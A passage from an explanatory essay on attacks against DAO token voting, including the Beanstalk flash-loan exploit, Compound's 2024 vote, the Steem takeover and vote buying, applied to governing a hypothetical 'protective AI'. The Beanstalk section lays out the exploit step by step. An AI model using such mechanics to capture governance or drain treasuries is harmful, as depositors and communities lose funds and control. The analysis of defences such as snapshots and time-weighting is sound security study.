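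Some writers dispute that the attacker bought a majority. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, calculates from blockchain data that the half ether represented only 0.017 percent of the main vault's shares. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, arrives at 90.7 percent by counting only the tokens that could vote. Both figures are correct, and the attack was so cheap because few shares had been converted into voting tokens. The largest depositor converted 2,837 shares, nearly the whole vault and more than 5,000 times the attacker's stake, over an hour after the money had gone. Late conversions did save some other vaults.

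Term is a poor guide to the price of an ordinary governance token because the flaw was in a custom governance wrapper that Term had built around its vaults. The vaults used standard technology from another project, Yearn, which said its standard vaults were not exposed. BonkDAO is a better guide because it used the same voting software as hundreds of other DAOs.

#### Hifi Finance

In October 2026 an attacker won control of Hifi Finance in a last-minute vote, and about $1 million in collateral moved. The attacker's funds came through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money comes from. The attacker later created 25 million new governance tokens, much as the buyer at Build Finance had done. This account relies on one blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, cited in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*, so the figures are less certain than those for BonkDAO or Term.

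### From a treasury to a protective AI

QuillAudits recommends that DAOs set their quorum so that buying it costs more than an attacker could take from the treasury. A DAO can at least attempt this because it knows what it owns. Nobody can do the same for a protective AI, because no balance sheet records what someone would gain by changing its behavior. Suppose an AI refuses to help a government identify the organizers of a protest. Changing the AI's behavior might be worth as much to that government as staying in power.

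The token's price would not reflect the value of controlling the AI either. Investors pay for what they expect a token to earn them, such as a share of fees or a higher price later. A token might be worth $500 million to them while control of the AI was worth many billions to one government. The people with the most to lose might hold no tokens. The protesters in this example depend on the AI, but that does not give them a vote.

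The other costs of an attack are also lower for a state. It does not need to resell the tokens, so it can keep them and vote with them for years. If it changes the AI quietly, the tokens may even hold their value. Its own courts are unlikely to punish it. It might also get votes for free by ordering an exchange in its territory to vote with customers' tokens.

The nearest precedent is Steem, which Justin Sun wanted to merge into Tron, a blockchain he had founded. He was not trying to empty a treasury. The people running Steem froze his tokens when they discovered the purchase. According to a16z crypto, he still won after involving major exchanges and spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on more tokens. If one entrepreneur with a strategic motive could defeat a community that knew about his purchase and opposed him, a government probably could too.

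Limiting what a vote can do would reduce the value of an attack. For example, the members of an AI's DAO might choose operators and approve safety tests but be unable to issue new tokens or remove the AI's central protections. The ban on new tokens seems clearly worthwhile, since it would keep an attacker who wins one vote from using it to gain permanent control. But making the protections impossible to remove would bring back the danger of an AI that nobody can correct.

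Defenders of token voting can fairly reply that most of the targets above were neglected, as Indexed Finance and Term's vaults were. *BarnBridge Becomes Second Dormant-DAO Takeover in a Month, BlockSec Warns* describes an attacker who bought the cheap tokens of a project that had wound down without switching off its voting system. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that $20,200 of tokens put $9.5 million at risk on Neutron, which was already in maintenance mode.

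Winning a vote would cost far more if many people held and watched the token. If all the tokens together were worth $20 billion and holders of 30 percent of them voted against an attack, the attacker would need $6 billion of tokens at the listed price. Buying that many would drive the price up steeply and be difficult to hide, which would be a real barrier even to most governments.

But wide ownership is not enough to protect a DAO. At the price its attacker paid, the whole supply of BONK was worth about $440 million, and the DAO had some 18,000 members. The proposal was public for six days, and holders of another 1 percent of the supply could have defeated it, but they didn't vote. The dormant hyUSD token interested far fewer people, yet it survived because a developer was watching and knew how to reach the holders. A large market can even help an attacker gather tokens quickly. BONK's attacker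 gathered 1 percent of the supply in two days.

The difficulty of buying enough votes also depends on why people hold the token. An attacker's buying can raise the price, which tempts investors who would have opposed the attack to sell. a16z crypto suggests giving tokens benefits that only real supporters value, such as access to events, so that those holders demand a higher price. People who bought a protective AI's token because they rely on its protection might refuse to sell to a government at any price, but those who bought it as an investment would have good reason to accept a generous offer and could do so without knowing who the buyer was.

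## Borrowing votes: the 2022 Beanstalk takeover

Someone who buys a majority of the voting tokens has to raise the money first and may lose part of it if the price falls. Borrowing the tokens avoids most of both problems. The borrower votes, returns the tokens, and pays only for the duration of the loan. On a blockchain, the loan can be so short that the borrower needs almost no capital.

### How a flash loan works

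Lenders normally ask for collateral in case the borrower fails to repay. A flash loan needs none, because the borrower takes and repays it within one blockchain transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and the blockchain carries out either all of them or none. Hoang and Nguyen describe the sequence in *How To Stole An Election*. The lender's smart contract sends the money to a contract that the borrower wrote in advance. That contract uses the money, calling any other contracts it needs, and then makes the loan plus a fee available for the lender's contract to collect. If the lender's contract cannot collect the full amount, the blockchain undoes every step, including the loan.

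The lender can therefore deal with anonymous strangers, and only the lender's funds limit the size of the loan. A borrower whose attempt fails loses at most a transaction fee. Flash loans also have ordinary uses, such as profiting from price differences between exchanges or refinancing a debt. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aave and similar lending services handled $12.3 billion in flash loans in 2023.

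A DAO is vulnerable to flash loans if its contract weighs votes by current token balances. Suppose such a DAO has one million tokens. In a single transaction, someone could borrow 600,000 of them, vote for a proposal, trigger its execution and return the tokens. The borrower holds 60 percent of the tokens when the contract counts the votes. Nobody can intervene, because no other transaction can run in the middle of this one.

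### The attack of April 17, 2022

Beanstalk issued Bean, a stablecoin meant to stay at one dollar, but held no reserves to back it. Beans were worth a dollar largely because people could exchange them for other assets in trading pools. Anyone could deposit Beans, or shares in one of these pools, in a store called the Silo and receive voting power, called Stalk, based on the value of the deposit.

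An ordinary vote lasted about a week, but a function called emergencyCommit could execute a proposal after 24 hours if two-thirds of all Stalk supported it.

Members had warned of the danger beforehand. According to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*, a user called Mr Mochi wrote on February 12 that the rules did not account for flash loan attacks. The founders' account answered that manipulation was "not a concern in any capacity" until people could trade Stalk. But an attacker did not need to buy Stalk, because a large enough deposit would create it.

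On April 16, the attacker exchanged 73 ether, worth about $220,000, for 212,858 Beans and deposited them. The deposit gave the attacker more than the 0.1 percent of Stalk required to make a proposal, and the attacker submitted two. Proposal 18 would hand over Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, though its code was not yet on the blockchain for anyone to read. Proposal 19 would donate $250,000 to Ukraine.

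Just over a day later, the attacker sent a single transaction that did the rest. The security firm PeckShield broke it down into 20 steps, which rekt.news' *Beanstalk* reproduces. In outline, the transaction did the following:

1. It borrowed $1 billion in three dollar stablecoins from Aave, plus 32.4 million Beans and 11.6 million LUSD, another stablecoin, from two exchanges.
2. It put the money into trading pools that included Bean and received about 854 million pool shares.
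3. It deposited those shares in the Silo, which gave the attacker between 67 and 80 percent of all Stalk, depending on the source.
4. It voted for proposal 18 and called emergencyCommit. The contract confirmed that a day had passed and that support exceeded two-thirds, and executed the proposal.
5. The proposal's code sent the attacker everything in the Silo, including the shares deposited moments before.
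6. It cashed in the shares and repaid the loans. Aave received its $1 billion and a fee of $900,000.
7. It sent $250,000 to a Ukrainian donation fund and converted the remaining stablecoins into ether, leaving the attacker with 24,830 ether.

The attacker then moved the ether through Tornado Cash to hide where it went. Apart from transaction fees, they had put up only the 73 ether spent on Beans the day before.

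### Damage and profit

Accounts of the attack give losses of about $182 million or about $76 million, and both figures are reasonable. The higher figure came from PeckShield, according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022), and it matches the value of everything the attacker removed. Excluding the attacker's own deposit, the attacker used proposal 18 to take about 81 million shares in stablecoin pools, 36 million Beans, and a share in another pool that yielded 10,883 ether and 32.5 million Beans. At $1 per Bean and per stablecoin pool share, and about $3,060 per ether, these assets were worth roughly $183 million.

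More than half of this was Beans, which the attacker couldn't sell after emptying the pools where people exchanged them. Two days later a Bean was worth about 6.5 cents. The developers destroyed the roughly 36 million Beans left in the attacker's contract. At a public meeting on the day of the attack, which Beanstalk recorded, the founders explained the gap the same way, saying that the larger total included Beans at their earlier value and the smaller counted only other assets.

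Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, instead attributes the difference to loan repayments, fees and unfavorable prices when the attacker cashed out. These cannot explain a gap of about $100 million. The fee to Aave was under $1 million, and repaying the loan only returned money the attacker had borrowed.

Estimates of the profit itself range from about $75 million to $80 million, probably because people converted the ether at different prices. The larger figure is better for judging the harm to depositors, since they had counted their Beans as savings, while the smaller figure shows what the attacker stood to gain.

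### Why it worked

The most important condition was that emergencyCommit read current balances. Beanstalk's leaders acknowledged in a summary quoted by The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* that their measure of support was not resistant to flash loans. Only other decisions used snapshots, although Wango and colleagues describe this vote as snapshot-based. The rules for budget proposals, which Hoang and Nguyen reproduce, fixed each member's Stalk at the time of submission. Beanstalk therefore protected decisions about spending some of its money better than decisions that could replace its code.

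The emergency route also executed the proposal immediately. The attacker had to recover the deposit before the transaction ended to repay the loans, and proposal 18 sent the attacker that deposit along with everyone else's. If execution had come even one block later, the attacker would have needed another way to withdraw the deposit, or enough money to keep a $1 billion position open.

The founders saw the proposal during the day's notice, although Halborn writes that it apparently went unnoticed. At the meeting they said that proposals 18 and 19 were the first that the development team had not known about in advance, which they found "a little eyebrow raising." They took both for the same donation to Ukraine and did nothing. Even a correct reading would have been of little use if no one could act on it, but the founders still owned the contract and could have paused it, as they did after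 the attack.

The attack also depended on market conditions. The founders said that the amount of money in the Bean pools, and the share of Beans held there, had risen sharply in the preceding week. That let the attacker create enough pool shares to reach the two-thirds threshold. The same attempt a month earlier might have fallen short, even with the same contract and loan.

Beanstalk had paid Omniscia for an audit. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia said the exploited code differed from what it had examined. The founders disputed this, saying the emergency function had been there from the start. An auditor who examined the function might have passed it anyway. Stephens points out that every check in it worked as written. The mistake was assuming that anyone with two-thirds of the deposits would have a lasting interest in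 Beanstalk. He adds that the flash loan only made the attack cheap, since anyone rich enough could have done the same with their own money.

### What happened to Beanstalk

The founders paused the contract, removed its voting system and reported the theft to the FBI. They also revealed their identities, partly to counter suspicions of an inside job. The project offered to let the attacker keep 10 percent of the stolen funds in exchange for returning the rest.

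In June 2022 Stalk holders approved a replacement governance system, with no votes against. Beanstalk Farms' *BFP-73* moved voting off the blockchain, fixed voting weights at the time of the proposal, and gave a multisig of community members and developers the job of carrying out the result. Five of its seven signers had to agree, and two more signers were to join before the relaunch. The signers could disregard a vote distorted by a flash loan or another attack, and could act without a vote in an emergency.

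The project then tried to borrow $77 million to replace what it had lost but raised only about $10 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Beanstalk Farms comes back for round two after $182 million exploit*. It relaunched in August 2022 after two further audits. The outsider's attack had led the community to entrust the system to a multisig of nine people. Under Beanstalk Farms' *BCM Verification*, only the multisig can upgrade the contract, though later proposals were expected to restore open voting on the blockchain.

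Bean never recovered for long. At a meeting published by Beanstalk (2025), one founder put the price at about 22 cents, and participants debated whether the project was dead. RWA.xyz later showed a price of 25 cents and only two active addresses in a month. The attack was not the only cause, because the founder said the system had briefly resumed issuing new Beans less than a year before the meeting. Beanstalk still had about $1 billion of debts and no reliable way to keep its token at a dollar.

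### Loans that last for days

Anyone with enough collateral can also borrow votes without a flash loan, because many holders place their tokens in lending pools to earn interest. The borrower needs real capital but gets the collateral back. The borrower also owes tokens rather than dollars, and so loses nothing if the token's price falls. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, borrowing $13 million of tokens for a week would cost about $12,500.

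In January 2022, members of MakerDAO, which issues the stablecoin DAI, held a poll on making it easy to exchange DAI for another stablecoin, TUSD. Justin Sun, the buyer in the Steem takeover, had ties to TUSD. CoinDesk's *Tron’s Justin Sun Accused of ‘Governance Attack’ on DeFi Lender Compound* (2022) quotes a contributor to the consultancy GFX Labs saying that Sun borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token, presumably to vote, and returned it unused after people noticed. The poll failed.

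A few days later, Sun's wallet borrowed 99,000 COMP, worth over $13 million. COMP is the governance token of the lending service Compound. The wallet then sent 102,000 COMP to the exchange Binance. The next day, someone whose address had received $9 million of COMP from Binance proposed letting Compound's users borrow against TUSD. Nobody could prove that Sun controlled that address. Feichtinger and colleagues list the Compound case as another failed attempt.

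It is debatable whether this was an attack. AMBCrypto's *Justin Sun lands in fresh controversy, accused of ‘Governance attack’* reports that Sun replied that he had discussed the plan with Compound's team before borrowing any COMP. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, argued that borrowing tokens to make a proposal was not an attack, because voters would still judge the proposal and had two days to respond before voting began. Tally noted that Compound explicitly allowed such borrowing and that Sun had done it before to support an earlier TUSD proposal, which most voters liked. But Tally also found strong opposition among members to voting with borrowed tokens.

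Leshner's defense is reasonable if borrowed tokens are used only to make a proposal, which commits nobody to anything. It is weaker if they also help decide the vote. By his count, about seven million COMP were in circulation, so Sun had borrowed roughly 1.4 percent of them. With Compound's usual turnout of 4 to 5 percent, that was too little to win alone but could have tipped a close vote.

### Snapshots, delays and time-weighted balances

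A snapshot taken before voting opens defeats a flash loan completely, because the contract looks up each voter's balance at the end of an earlier block, when any flash loan in that block has already been repaid. If Beanstalk's emergency vote had used balances from the time of the proposal, the attacker would have had well under 1 percent of the Stalk. The contract must also use the same snapshot for every voter. Stephens warns that allowing several snapshots for one vote could let the same tokens count twice.

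The delay before the snapshot varies widely. In the survey by Feichtinger and colleagues, it was one block (about 12 seconds) at ENS, which manages names for blockchain addresses. It was 7,200 blocks (one day) at Aave, 13,140 (nearly two days) at Compound, and 21,600 (three days) at Arbitrum. One block is enough to stop a flash loan, and a delay of days also gives opponents time to delegate their tokens.

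However, someone with collateral can exploit the same delay. They can borrow tokens a minute before the snapshot, return them a minute after, and still vote with full weight for the whole voting period. Taking the snapshot before the proposal becomes public does not fix this, because the attacker knows when they will submit it and can borrow beforehand. Defenders would learn of the proposal too late to acquire tokens that count in the vote.

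Time-weighted voting counts balances over a longer period. Wango and colleagues propose recording an address's tokens at many points, *t*₀ to *t*ₘ, and multiplying each by a weight that the community chooses:

Voting power = *w*₀*t*₀ + *w*₁*t*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*t*ₘ

With 30 daily records weighted equally, each weight is 1/30, so someone who borrows three million tokens for one day gets 100,000 votes. To get three million votes, they would have to keep the loan for all 30 days or borrow 90 million tokens for one day. The interest would be the same, but the one-day loan would need 30 times the collateral, and the lending pools might not have that many tokens. The 30-day loan would give other members a month to notice it.

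Liquity, a lending project, uses a similar rule. ChainSecurity, which audited its contracts, explains that newly deposited tokens start with no voting power and gain it steadily over time. Curve, an exchange, instead requires holders to lock up their tokens for up to four years and gives more votes for longer locks.

| How the DAO sets voting power | Flash loan | Loan for an hour around the snapshot or vote | Loan for several months |
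|---|---|---|---|
| Current balances | Full votes | Full votes | Full votes |
| One earlier snapshot | No votes | Full votes | Full votes |
| Average over the past 30 days | No votes | About 0.1% of full votes | Full votes |
| Tokens locked for a year | No votes, because the borrower cannot repay in time | No votes, for the same reason | Votes only if the loan can stay open until the lock ends |

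These protections also have drawbacks. Wango and colleagues note that time-weighting gives new members little say and can entrench long-standing members whose interests have changed. It also does little to protect a young DAO, where nobody has held tokens for long. Snapshots have much milder drawbacks, and there seems to be no good reason for a DAO not to use them.

### Votes without a stake

The usual reason for giving large holders more votes is that they have the most to lose from a bad decision. Every method above lets someone vote without that risk. The Beanstalk attacker held a majority for one transaction. Someone who borrows tokens across a snapshot returns them before the decision takes effect. The first attacker at Indexed Finance sold the tokens before voting ended.

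Snapshots and time-weighting cannot fully fix this because they measure only past holdings. A lock applies to future holdings, but it is imperfect too. Someone who locks a million borrowed tokens still owes a million tokens, so if the price halves, the value of the debt also halves and the borrower loses nothing on the tokens.

A voter with a large stake in the outcome can also have interests that conflict with everyone else's. Tally pointed out that Sun was often the largest supplier of TUSD to lending services, so he stood to gain if Compound accepted it. Compound's depositors would have borne much of the added risk.

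### An AI with a faster route for urgent updates

A protective AI would need a way to make changes quickly. If someone discovered a phrase that switched off its safeguards, waiting a week for a vote could be disastrous. Fast action has helped DeFi projects facing the same problem. *Legitimate Overrides*, a dataset of emergency responses on blockchains, lists 137 interventions that prevented $2.51 billion in losses.

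Suppose the AI's DAO allows a week for ordinary updates but lets two-thirds of the voting power approve an urgent one after a day. An attacker will choose the easier route, so careful rules for ordinary updates would offer no protection if the rules for urgent ones were weaker. At Beanstalk, anyone with enough votes could use emergencyCommit for any proposal, even when there was no emergency.

An attacker could use a flash loan to change a contract's list of approved model versions within one transaction. The model running in a data center would change later, when honest operators installed the attacker's version from the list. The Beanstalk attacker paid Aave's $900,000 fee out of the stolen money. An AI's DAO might have little money to steal, but a government could easily pay such a fee.

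Using an earlier snapshot of token holdings for urgent votes would prevent this attack without slowing the votes down. Beanstalk could have kept its 24-hour rule and still defeated the flash loan. The DAO could also restrict what an urgent vote can do, for example by allowing it only to restore a version members had already approved, or by making any other urgent change expire unless an ordinary vote confirms it. Restoring an old version would not fix a flaw that every version shares, so the DAO would probably need temporary patches as well. But even a patch that lasts a week could be enough for a government that wants the AI silent during an election.

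Time-weighted voting would be less useful for governing an AI system than for protecting a treasury. It deters thieves, who want to borrow tokens briefly and leave, but a government could buy tokens and wait until they carried full voting weight.

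## Votes held by a few: concentration, delegation and bribery

If a few people hold a majority of a DAO's votes, an attacker may be able to control it by paying, persuading or threatening them, without buying or borrowing a majority. The safety of token voting therefore depends on how many separate people an attacker would have to influence.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of votes that the largest holder, or the ten largest, control. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, sums up the whole distribution in one number. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many holders has everything. For *n* holders with holdings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and an average holding of *m*, it adds up the differences between all pairs of holders:

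Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*)

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together control a majority of the votes. It suits voting better than the Gini coefficient because the outcome of a vote depends on who can reach a threshold. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) gives the example of two holders with 65 and 35 percent. Their Gini coefficient is only 0.15, which looks fairly equal, but the larger holder wins every vote.

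All of these measures treat each address as a separate person. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, point out that someone with 51 percent of the tokens could spread them over many addresses and make a DAO look decentralized. Their alternative first groups voters whose interests align across a series of votes, then measures how evenly the tokens are spread over those blocs. In its simplest version, the result depends only on *p*, the largest bloc's share:

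Voting-bloc entropy = −log₂ *p*

A bloc with all the tokens gives 0, a largest bloc with half of them gives 1, and one with a quarter gives 2.

Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens, and six addresses hold 30, 25, 15, 15, 10 and 5 of them. The table shows how each measure changes if 94 new holders each buy a tiny fraction of a token, or if the addresses with 30, 15 and 15 tokens turn out to belong to one person.

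| Measure | Six independent holders | With 94 tiny holders added | With three addresses under one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest address's share | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Gini coefficient of addresses | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Nakamoto coefficient of addresses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voting-bloc entropy | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.74 |

The tiny holders raise the Gini coefficient almost to its maximum without changing who can win a vote. The hidden owner can win alone with 60 votes, but only the entropy changes.

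The entropy in the last column assumes that someone knows about the hidden owner. Outsiders can't see people's interests, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from how addresses have voted. But voters who agree on a run of uncontroversial proposals may look like a bloc, and a careful owner of several addresses could have them vote differently on unimportant matters to look like several people.

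Low turnout also concentrates power. In an example from Fábrega and colleagues, half the tokens do not vote and ordinary voters favor a proposal by two to one, but large holders with 12.6 percent of all tokens can still defeat it.

### How concentrated DAOs are

The most recent figures come from Madhwal and colleagues, who examined 52 DAOs on October 5, 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled 42 percent of the delegated votes, the five largest controlled 89 percent, and the ten largest controlled 98 percent. The median Nakamoto coefficient was 2, and the highest in the sample was 15.

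In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the calculation was possible, the largest delegate could reach the quorum alone. That does not guarantee a win, since others can still vote no, but the quorum provides no protection against that delegate. The proportion was almost the same among recently active DAOs (14 of 23), so inactive projects do not explain the result. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes put together, so nobody could pass anything until more holders delegated. If a DAO in that position governed a protective AI, its members could not correct the AI.

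Voting power tends to be less concentrated in large, well-known DAOs than in the median DAO. When Feichtinger and colleagues measured delegated votes in March 2024, the Nakamoto coefficient was 12 at Compound and 17 at ENS. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) nevertheless reports Gini coefficients of 0.99 for voting power at both, and at Uniswap. Both can be true because a great many people hold very small amounts of these tokens. But 12 delegates is still a small group, and fewer still decide an actual vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that three voters, on average, cast a majority of the votes on a Compound proposal.

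Raw token balances are a poor guide to who has power. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that the largest holding of Uniswap's token belongs to the DAO's own timelock and the second largest is at an address where people send tokens to destroy them. Neither holding can be used to vote. Excluding such addresses increases the remaining holders' shares, and excluding everyone who has not delegated usually increases them further.

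Madhwal and colleagues found that DAOs with more valuable tokens had more holders and delegates, but they found no clear sign that the votes were more evenly spread. The comparison covered only 28 DAOs, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that recruiting another hundred thousand token holders to govern an AI would not by itself take power away from the largest holders.

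Low participation gives large holders even more power. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 342 DAOs in which participation averaged about 6 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary corporations. Voters who each held more than 5 percent of the vote on a proposal together controlled 76 percent of the voting power.

### What delegation gains and costs

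Delegation is the usual remedy for low turnout. Holders who delegate keep their tokens and can usually take back their votes at any time.

Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens and holders of 5 percent normally vote. Holders of another 20 percent then delegate to four well-known members, who receive equal shares and always vote, raising turnout to 25 percent. An attacker who buys tokens on the market now needs about 2.5 million to be sure of outvoting everyone else, up from about 500,000. But any three of the four delegates acting together can now decide every vote, which makes the DAO easier to corrupt.

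Feichtinger and colleagues explain that a delegate may also be cheaper to bribe than a large holder, because delegates often own few tokens and so lose little if an attack destroys the token's value. But most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, and by taking a bribe they would risk their reputation, their future income and possibly prosecution. These risks are a reasonable deterrent to accepting a thief's money, but they give no protection against a government, which could threaten delegates openly.

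Delegation has concentrated votes in some DAOs and made little difference in others. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest voters' combined share of votes in 48 DAOs with and without delegation, using balances from September 2025. Delegation raised that share by more than five percentage points in a fifth of the DAOs, and by 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. In about 40 percent of the DAOs that offered delegation, it made a negligible difference, apparently because few holders used it.

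0x, an exchange project, was the only DAO in the study where delegation made votes less concentrated. It is also the only one that lets holders split their votes among several delegates. In the others, a holder who delegates must give all their votes to one person. Allowing holders to split their votes seems a clear improvement, though it helps only if they do it.

### The Compound vote of July 2024

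Compound was one of the less concentrated DAOs when a group of buyers won a vote over the objections of many of the DAO's active members. The group, which called itself the Golden Boys and was led by a trader known as Humpy, wanted Compound to put part of its treasury into a vault the group had designed.

In their study of how DAOs exercise power, Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 addresses. Over four months, these addresses received 563,790 COMP tokens through four exchanges, mostly KuCoin and ByBit. The group borrowed another 118,089 COMP from Compound's own lending service, bringing its total to over 680,000, nearly 7 percent of the supply. Other members suspected it had about 325,000.

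The first two proposals failed. The third asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, and was also losing for most of the voting period. In the last 34 minutes, supporters cast 563,591 of their 682,191 votes, or about 83 percent. The last vote came eight minutes before the deadline. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

Pahari and colleagues partly blame apathy, since fewer people opposed each successive proposal. But opponents still cast more than 630,000 votes, over 6 percent of all COMP. Compound proposals usually draw 4 to 5 percent on both sides combined, so that many votes would have defeated most of them. The bigger problem was that opponents couldn't see how many votes they needed until it was too late to find more.

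The buyers argued that they had followed the rules by acquiring their tokens legally, making their proposals in public, accepting two defeats and winning the third vote by a majority. They also argued that the vault would earn COMP holders a return on idle tokens. Compound sold voting power to anyone who wanted it, so on this view it had little reason to object when buyers used that power.

Critics replied that following the voting rules did not entitle the buyers to send treasury funds to their own vault. According to Balietti and colleagues, many in the community saw the vote as an attack for personal gain. The buyers had also split their holdings among many addresses and held back most of their votes, which kept other members from judging the threat.

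Both sides had a point, because they were using different standards. The buyers won fairly if a DAO's rules are all that makes a decision legitimate, but if the treasury exists for a purpose that the members share, a majority can betray that purpose. Compound's contract checked only whether the rules were followed. A protective AI would also need to be held to its purpose, since a vote to stop protecting people could follow every rule and still defeat the reason for having the AI.

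The two sides settled within days. Humpy cancelled the proposal before it took effect, and in return Compound contributors proposed paying 30 percent of the lending service's reserves to people who locked up COMP. (Balietti and colleagues attribute the 30 percent to the original proposal, but it was part of the settlement.) The new plan would benefit holders in general, so it was far more defensible than the original. Even so, winning one vote had given the buyers enough leverage to bargain over Compound's money. The DAO later appointed a vetoer.

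### A change of control at Abracadabra

At Compound, hundreds of thousands of votes opposed the buyers. By contrast, White reports that a low-turnout vote in June 2026 gave "stewardship" of Abracadabra, which issued a stablecoin called MIM, to a new group. The group promised to revive the project after a series of hacks had left about $21 million of bad debt.

Days later, wallets belonging to the treasury sold around $500,000 of MIM. In July the project promised a plan to restore the coin's value and then stopped posting. A week after that promise, wallets the project controlled moved about $8.3 million without explanation, some of it to a Binance address. By the end of September, Abracadabra had proposed to shut down. It listed $900,000 in assets behind 22 million MIM, or about four cents per coin, and did not mention the $8.3 million. If that money had been available to holders, they could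 have received about 42 cents per coin.

One commentator called this looting, but nobody has established where all the money went or who decided to move it. The voting record does show that only two wallets voted on the shutdown proposal. In the June vote, the group had apparently not needed to buy a majority, take out a loan or exploit a flaw in the code, because it had asked for control and few people had voted on the request.

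A protective AI could change hands in the same way. Its original maintainers might run out of money or interest, and a well-funded organization might offer to take over the servers and the updates. Voters would have good reason to accept and might have no other offers. After the takeover, voters would have to notice any change in the AI's behavior and find someone else able to run it.

### Exchanges and the Steem takeover

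Many people who buy a token leave it with an exchange. The exchange then holds the keys, and whoever holds a token's keys can usually vote with it. Justin Sun's takeover of Steem in 2020 showed how much this matters.

Steem was the blockchain behind the social network Steemit. Its users elected witnesses, who produced the blocks and decided which version of the software to run. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that each vote was weighted by the voter's locked coins, plus those of anyone who had named the voter as a proxy. Each account could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and 20 seats went to the candidates with the most votes, so a bloc slightly larger than its rival could fill all 20. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) warned that a few large holders might already control the seats.

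After Sun acquired his stake in February 2020, the witnesses installed software that froze it. On March 2, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up coins their customers had deposited and used them to vote for witnesses who supported Sun. His candidates took all 20 seats and unfroze the stake.

The exchanges' customers had not agreed to this. After they protested, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes, saying that they had misunderstood what they were supporting. The old community won back some seats but never regained control. The exchanges withdrew their votes quickly, but recovering the coins took longer because, according to *SteemOps* (2021), Steem returned locked coins in 13 weekly installments.

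Pahari and colleagues report that none of the DAOs in their study that require token locking has suffered an attack by someone who bought tokens. Locking discourages buyers because it exposes them to a fall in the price. This deterrent does not apply to an exchange that locks its customers' coins, because the customers bear that risk.

Later in March, many of the losers copied the blockchain, without Sun's stake, and started a separate network called Hive. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists this split alongside earlier ones at Bitcoin and Ethereum. Being able to leave and start again protects members and limits what a takeover is worth. The Steem community could do this because anyone can copy a public blockchain, but members of an AI's DAO could not take the model with them unless they had its weights.

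### Custodians since Steem

Exchanges still hold enough tokens to affect votes. In the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, exchanges run by companies held on average over 10 percent of the tokens in circulation, compared with typical turnout of around 5 percent. In 2022 Binance delegated its customers' Uniswap tokens, and it reversed this only after an outcry. Lido, a large DeFi project, does not require voters to register. The researchers say that Binance has the largest holding there and could guarantee the result of a vote.

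Other organizations collect votes by offering a service. The exchange Curve pays a share of its profits to people who lock up their tokens. Many holders want the income but not the lock, so they give their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them permanently and issues a tradable substitute. The holders keep most of the income, and Convex gets the votes. In September 2025, Convex controlled 53 percent of the voting power at Curve, and a similar service called Aura controlled 65 percent at Balancer, another exchange. Neither needed an attack to gain this control, because the locking rule, which was meant to give power to committed holders, made voting inconvenient enough that most of them gave it up.

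A DAO can refuse to let custodians vote, but that also takes the vote away from their customers. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges should instead pass votes on to each customer, as stockbrokers can for shareholders. For a protective AI, this would be better than the exchange not voting or voting all its customers' tokens as a block, but it would still depend on the exchange's cooperation.

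### Why small holders sell their votes

Spreading tokens among many independent people would deal with the problems described so far, but Vitalik Buterin has pointed out that it can make bribery worse. A small holder has little to lose from an attack and almost no influence over whether it succeeds, so selling the vote cheaply can be rational.

Suppose an attack would cut a token's price from $1 to 20 cents. Someone with 100 tokens would lose $80. But if their 100 votes have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, selling them adds less than one cent to their expected loss, so an offer of $1 is a good deal. If 10,000 such people accept, the attacker gets a million votes for $10,000 and the sellers lose $800,000 between them, even though each made a sensible choice given what the others were doing.

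A holder with 30 percent of the tokens would not sell so cheaply, because their votes would probably decide the outcome. Fábrega and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralized. Successful bribery then makes the DAO centralized again, because everyone who took the money votes as one bloc.

This is part of Buterin's wider criticism of coin voting, his term for one token, one vote. Small holders have little reason to study proposals, large holders can favor their own interests over those of users who don't own the token, and anyone can gain votes without the financial stake behind them by buying votes or borrowing tokens.

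The argument assumes that holders care only about money. Some would refuse to sell their votes on principle, especially if they relied on a protective AI themselves. But with turnout at 5 percent, an attacker could win without them by buying votes from a small part of the 95 percent who don't use theirs.

### Vote markets

Vote markets remove most of the work of finding and paying 10,000 small holders separately. Feichtinger and colleagues describe one such market, Paladin Lending, in which holders deposit tokens in a shared pool. When someone pays to use the votes, a smart contract moves some of the tokens into a separate contract and delegates their voting power to the buyer. Buyers never have access to the tokens, so they need no collateral. When the fee runs out, the tokens go back to the pool, and depositors share the income. In 2024 the pools were too small for anyone to take over a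 DAO with them alone.

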